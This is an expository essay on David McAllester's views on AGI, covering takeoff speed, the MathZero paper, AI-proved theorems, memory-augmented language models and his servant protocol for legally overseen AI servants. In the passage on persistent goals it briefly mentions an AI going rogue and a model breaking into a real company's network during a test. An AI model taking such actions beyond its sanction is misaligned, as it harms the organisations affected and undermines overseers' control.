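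Faster research shortens the gap between early AGI and self-improvement. If closing that gap would take ten years at the old pace, doubling the pace reduces it to five. This does no harm if AI speeds up safety research just as much, because people then learn the same amount about safety in half the time. It is a problem if safety research depends more than capabilities research does on slow human judgment, or on watching what happens when millions of people use a system.

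A short gap does have one advantage, because tests on an early system are most useful if the later, dangerous system resembles it. A very long gap would give researchers plenty of time, but they might spend it studying the wrong kind of system. Experiments on the chatbots of 2024 could teach them a good deal about a machine built in 2028 by the same methods, but perhaps little about one built in 2054 on different principles.

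In 1972 McCarthy argued that people could put off decisions about human-level AI until researchers understood it well enough to build it, because by then they would know much more about the consequences. But developers build deep networks without that understanding. They have to learn much of what they need to know by testing finished models, so McAllester's test bed matters more now than when he proposed it.

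Even if the gap is only a few years, takeoff could be slow. The gap ends when self-improvement begins, and how fast AI improves after that is a separate question. If AI takes over research bit by bit, there might also be no clear moment when the gap ends and the chain reaction starts.

How much a short gap matters depends on the speed of the takeoff. If AI takes ten years to go from human level to far beyond it, people can keep testing and correcting systems throughout. If it takes a few weeks, as McCarthy expected, they will have to rely on what they already learned.

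## His papers and lectures after the rise of deep learning

McAllester's later statements come from his technical papers and teaching. He gives no percentages in them, but he is more specific than before about what kind of machine he expected.

### MathZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play go and chess at a superhuman level within hours by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. In *MathZero, the Classification Problem, and Set-Theoretic Type Theory*, McAllester (2020) asked whether a program could learn mathematics the same way.

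For the rules of the game of mathematics, McAllester proposed a version of dependent type theory, a formal language for definitions and theorems in which a computer can check every proof. Mathematics has no obvious way to win, so he proposed the classification problem as the goal, which is to list all the instances of a given concept "up to isomorphism".

Two objects are isomorphic if relabelling the elements of one turns it into the other. The sets {a, b, c} and {7, 8, 9} are isomorphic because we can relabel a as 7, b as 8 and c as 9. A plain set has no structure beyond its elements, so any two finite sets of the same size are isomorphic. A list of finite sets up to isomorphism therefore has one entry for each size, and these sizes are the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. A program written to classify finite sets would arrive at numbers without anyone building them in.

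Another of his examples is like a box of balls, each painted red or blue. If the program may relabel the balls but not the colours, only the number of each colour matters, such as two red and one blue. Classifying boxes this way leads to the idea of a "bag", a collection that can contain the same item more than once. If the program may also relabel the colours, two red and one blue is the same as two blue and one red.

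Richer concepts add structure to a set. McAllester defined a group, one of the basic objects of algebra, in two lines:

Magma ≡ Σ_{s:Set} (s × s → s)

Group ≡ S_{M:Magma} Φ(M)

The first line defines a magma as a set s with an operation that combines any two elements of s into an element of s. The second selects the magmas that satisfy the group axioms, Φ. Two groups are isomorphic if relabelling the elements turns one operation into the other.

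His main theorem is that isomorphic objects are interchangeable in this language, so whatever is true of one is true of the other. To guarantee this, the language has to rule out some tests. For example, a program can't check whether the identity element of an arbitrary group is the number 7, because the result could differ between two isomorphic groups.

He described no learning algorithm and ran no experiments. He also didn't explain how to score a partial classification, which a learning program would need because many classification problems are too hard to finish. He gave no dates and didn't mention AGI, so the paper is evidence of what kind of machine he found interesting, but not of when he expected one.

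The system closest to his idea may be Minimo. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) introduced it four years later. Minimo starts with an untrained network and the axioms of one field (propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory in the experiments). It proposes conjectures, searches for proofs and learns from the results. When a search fails, it picks out statements that it did prove along the way and learns from them as if they had been its goals. It got better at proving logic textbook theorems that it hadn't seen in training.

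The goal in Minimo is to generate conjectures that are hard for the system but still provable, whereas the goal in MathZero would be to produce complete classifications. Difficulty is easier to score, but a hard theorem can be pointless. A classification gives mathematicians information about every instance of a concept.

### The proofs of 2026

McAllester listed MathZero as an open problem in his 2023 class on deep learning. In his lecture *A Timeline of Deep Learning*, McAllester (2024) called DeepMind's AlphaProof "a significant advance on this problem". AlphaProof had just helped DeepMind reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. McAllester was also surprised by the mathematical reasoning of o1, an OpenAI model that works through a long chain of thought before it answers.

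In the same lecture he wrote that great progress on proof assistants, such as Lean, seemed to be on the horizon, and he was right. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A Lean version of the proof existed the next day, and OpenAI released both that month with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. By djbinder's count in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics were resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

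The systems behind these proofs only partly resemble MathZero. Like MathZero, Lean uses dependent type theory, and language models learn partly from their own attempts at problems, much as AlphaZero learned from its own games. But the models start from human writing, including mathematics, and people posed the problems and defined the concepts in them. MathZero would have started from the rules alone and had to find interesting concepts itself. AlphaProof is in between, because it applied AlphaZero's method to proofs in Lean but began with a language model and practised on problems people had written.

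AI therefore reached the top level of mathematics by a method that McAllester's paper didn't describe. It is still an open question whether a program could reach that level from the axioms alone, but the question is less urgent now that another method works.

### The 2024 safety lecture

McAllester's most recent substantial statement about AGI is his autumn 2024 lecture *AI Safety*, the last of twenty topics on the page for his course *TTIC 31230*. The 2024 slides appear to be the final version, since he retired the following September. He ends them with a reference to "the coming age of AGI" but gives no year or probability for it. He also doesn't mention machines improving themselves, which had been central to his earlier statements.

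On one slide he asked whether it was too early to worry about safety. He answered that current architectures "seem unlikely to be adequate for AGI" and that future ones might be easier to interpret, which would make safety easier.

Whether he was right depends on what counts as an architecture. In the narrow sense, it is the design of the network, and nearly all language models use the transformer. The programmer antirez argues that reasoning models have the same architecture as earlier models and still produce one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, yet do well on tests that many people thought this design could never pass.

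McAllester used "architecture" more broadly, for any new general method of learning. His list of architectural ideas includes the transformer, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) and "Backtracking Chain of Thought", so reasoning models like o1 already counted as current architecture in 2024. He was right if developers need a new kind of memory before they can reach AGI, but wrong in both senses of the word if they reach it by making such models larger and training them for longer.

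AI has advanced a lot with the existing design. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is the length of task that a model has about a 50 per cent chance of completing. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, and the model may finish much sooner. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours on software tasks, and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. The second figure was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test the model.

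METR then added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the time horizon in METR's original data doubled every four months, or grew eightfold a year, and the update showed that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

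Progress was weaker on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America describes a test in which models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two that ranked highest on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

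These weaknesses are consistent with McAllester's claim, but they may have a different cause. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming. It is harder to use when success is hard to define or takes months to judge, as when choosing a new research direction. If this is the main obstacle, developers need a better way to judge answers, and a new architecture alone won't help much.

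### Memory architectures

McAllester expected the next architecture to be a language model with a memory outside the network that it could both read from and write to. He based this on an ordinary computer, whose processor has a few registers, small slots for the values it is currently working on. The processor loads values from a much larger memory into the registers, calculates with them and writes the results back.

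In his design the transformer acts as the processor, and its context, the text it is working on, acts as the registers. For example, if the machine reads in a newspaper that a country has a new president, it writes this to memory as a sentence. When someone asks about the president a month later, it loads the sentence into its context to answer. A standard model without such a memory would rely on its training and might name the previous president.

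McAllester thought a model that doesn't have to store facts in its parameters, the numerical weights of the network, might need much less training data. He also thought people could follow its "thought process" by watching what it reads and writes, and could correct its beliefs by editing the memory. This works only if the sentences in memory have the same meaning for the machine as for a human reader, which he thought engineers should be able to arrange.

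The basic idea, joining a neural network to a memory it could read and write, was already ten years old. Two systems that did this, the Neural Turing Machine and the Differentiable Neural Computer, date from 2014 and 2016, according to *ALER* (2026). *Modular Neural Computer* (2026) cites both and notes a clear gap between their promise and how they behaved in practice. McAllester added the expectation that the idea would succeed with language models. He predicted research on it "in the very near future" and said that he and his colleagues would try it at TTIC.

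About half a year after the lecture, *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) introduced models that look facts up in a database instead of memorising them. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) improved on this. When its model needs a fact, it produces a special marker. The system uses the network's internal state at that point as the search query and inserts the best-matching piece of text into the context before the model continues. Training doesn't reward the model for predicting the facts themselves, so it does little to make the model memorise them.

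Their results support McAllester's guess about training data. A model with 360 million parameters, tiny by current standards, predicted text from a simplified version of Wikipedia better than an ordinary model of the same size trained on forty times as much data. On a test of short factual questions, it did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far more capable model overall. It had an advantage on the Wikipedia test because its store probably contained most of the facts it needed, but it also beat ordinary models that Feldman and colleagues had trained on the same text. People can read and edit the store, as McAllester wanted.

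This is only half of his design, because the researchers fill the store beforehand and the model just reads from it. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) comes closer to the comparison with a processor. It describes a model trained to issue commands that read and write values in numbered memory slots. After each reasoning step, the system deletes the intermediate text from the context but keeps what the model wrote to memory.

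So he was right about the research, but it is less clear that such memories have changed the leading models. Feldman and colleagues describe their approach as a dramatic departure from the usual training of language models. The usual training still leaves facts mixed up with everything else in the parameters. Memory is more common in agents, which are AI systems that act as well as answer. In *Societal Impacts and Agent Safety*, Ammanabrolu lists it among an agent's components. A program can let an agent write notes to a file and read them later without changing the underlying network. That satisfies McAllester's description of reading and writing, but the network still holds most of what the agent knows, so people can't see or edit most of its beliefs.

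### Lasting goals

McAllester called current models safe because they had no persistent goals. An instruction gave a model a temporary goal, which it met with one response before waiting for the next instruction. He defined a persistent goal as one "pursued consistently through rounds of interaction with others", as when someone negotiates a contract. An AI with such a goal is "agentive". It might go rogue by misreading the goal, or do harm because the goal was too narrow.

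The part about single responses was soon out of date. Ammanabrolu defines an agent, at its simplest, as a system that uses tools in a loop to solve problems. A programming agent on a day-long task writes code, runs it, reads the errors and tries again, keeping the same goal throughout. Its goal ends with the task, so it may not be agentive in McAllester's full sense. An agent that dealt with the same suppliers for months on a company's behalf clearly would be.

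He also wrote that models lacked "their own independent" goals, but the dangers he described can also arise from a lasting goal that comes entirely from the user, or even from a passing one. For example, a model that breaks into a real company's network during a test is only carrying out its instructions. The claim that current models were safe therefore has much the same weakness as his 2014 claim that early AGI would be safe.

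He thought agentive AI was inevitable because anyone who refused to use it would lose to rivals who did. Once AI was competent enough, a company would earn more with an AI in charge, an army would fight better under AI generals, and a political campaign would do better with an AI manager.

This is a good argument about where events are heading, but not about when, because it applies only once AI is competent enough. Epoch's test suggests that in late 2026 AI wasn't ready to run a company. Well before AI can do that, though, companies can profit by giving agents small jobs and gradually longer ones, so agentive AI can arrive without any single decision to put a machine in charge. Governments could also slow its adoption, as they have restricted other profitable technologies. McAllester was counting on the law to control what kind of agents people could use.

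His proposal, the servant protocol, would legally limit AGI to personal servants, each with the servant mission he had suggested in 2014. The person each one served would be legally responsible for its actions and able to read its thoughts, which is why he wanted readable memories. The protocol would work only if both the law and the new kind of memory were ready before AGI arrived.
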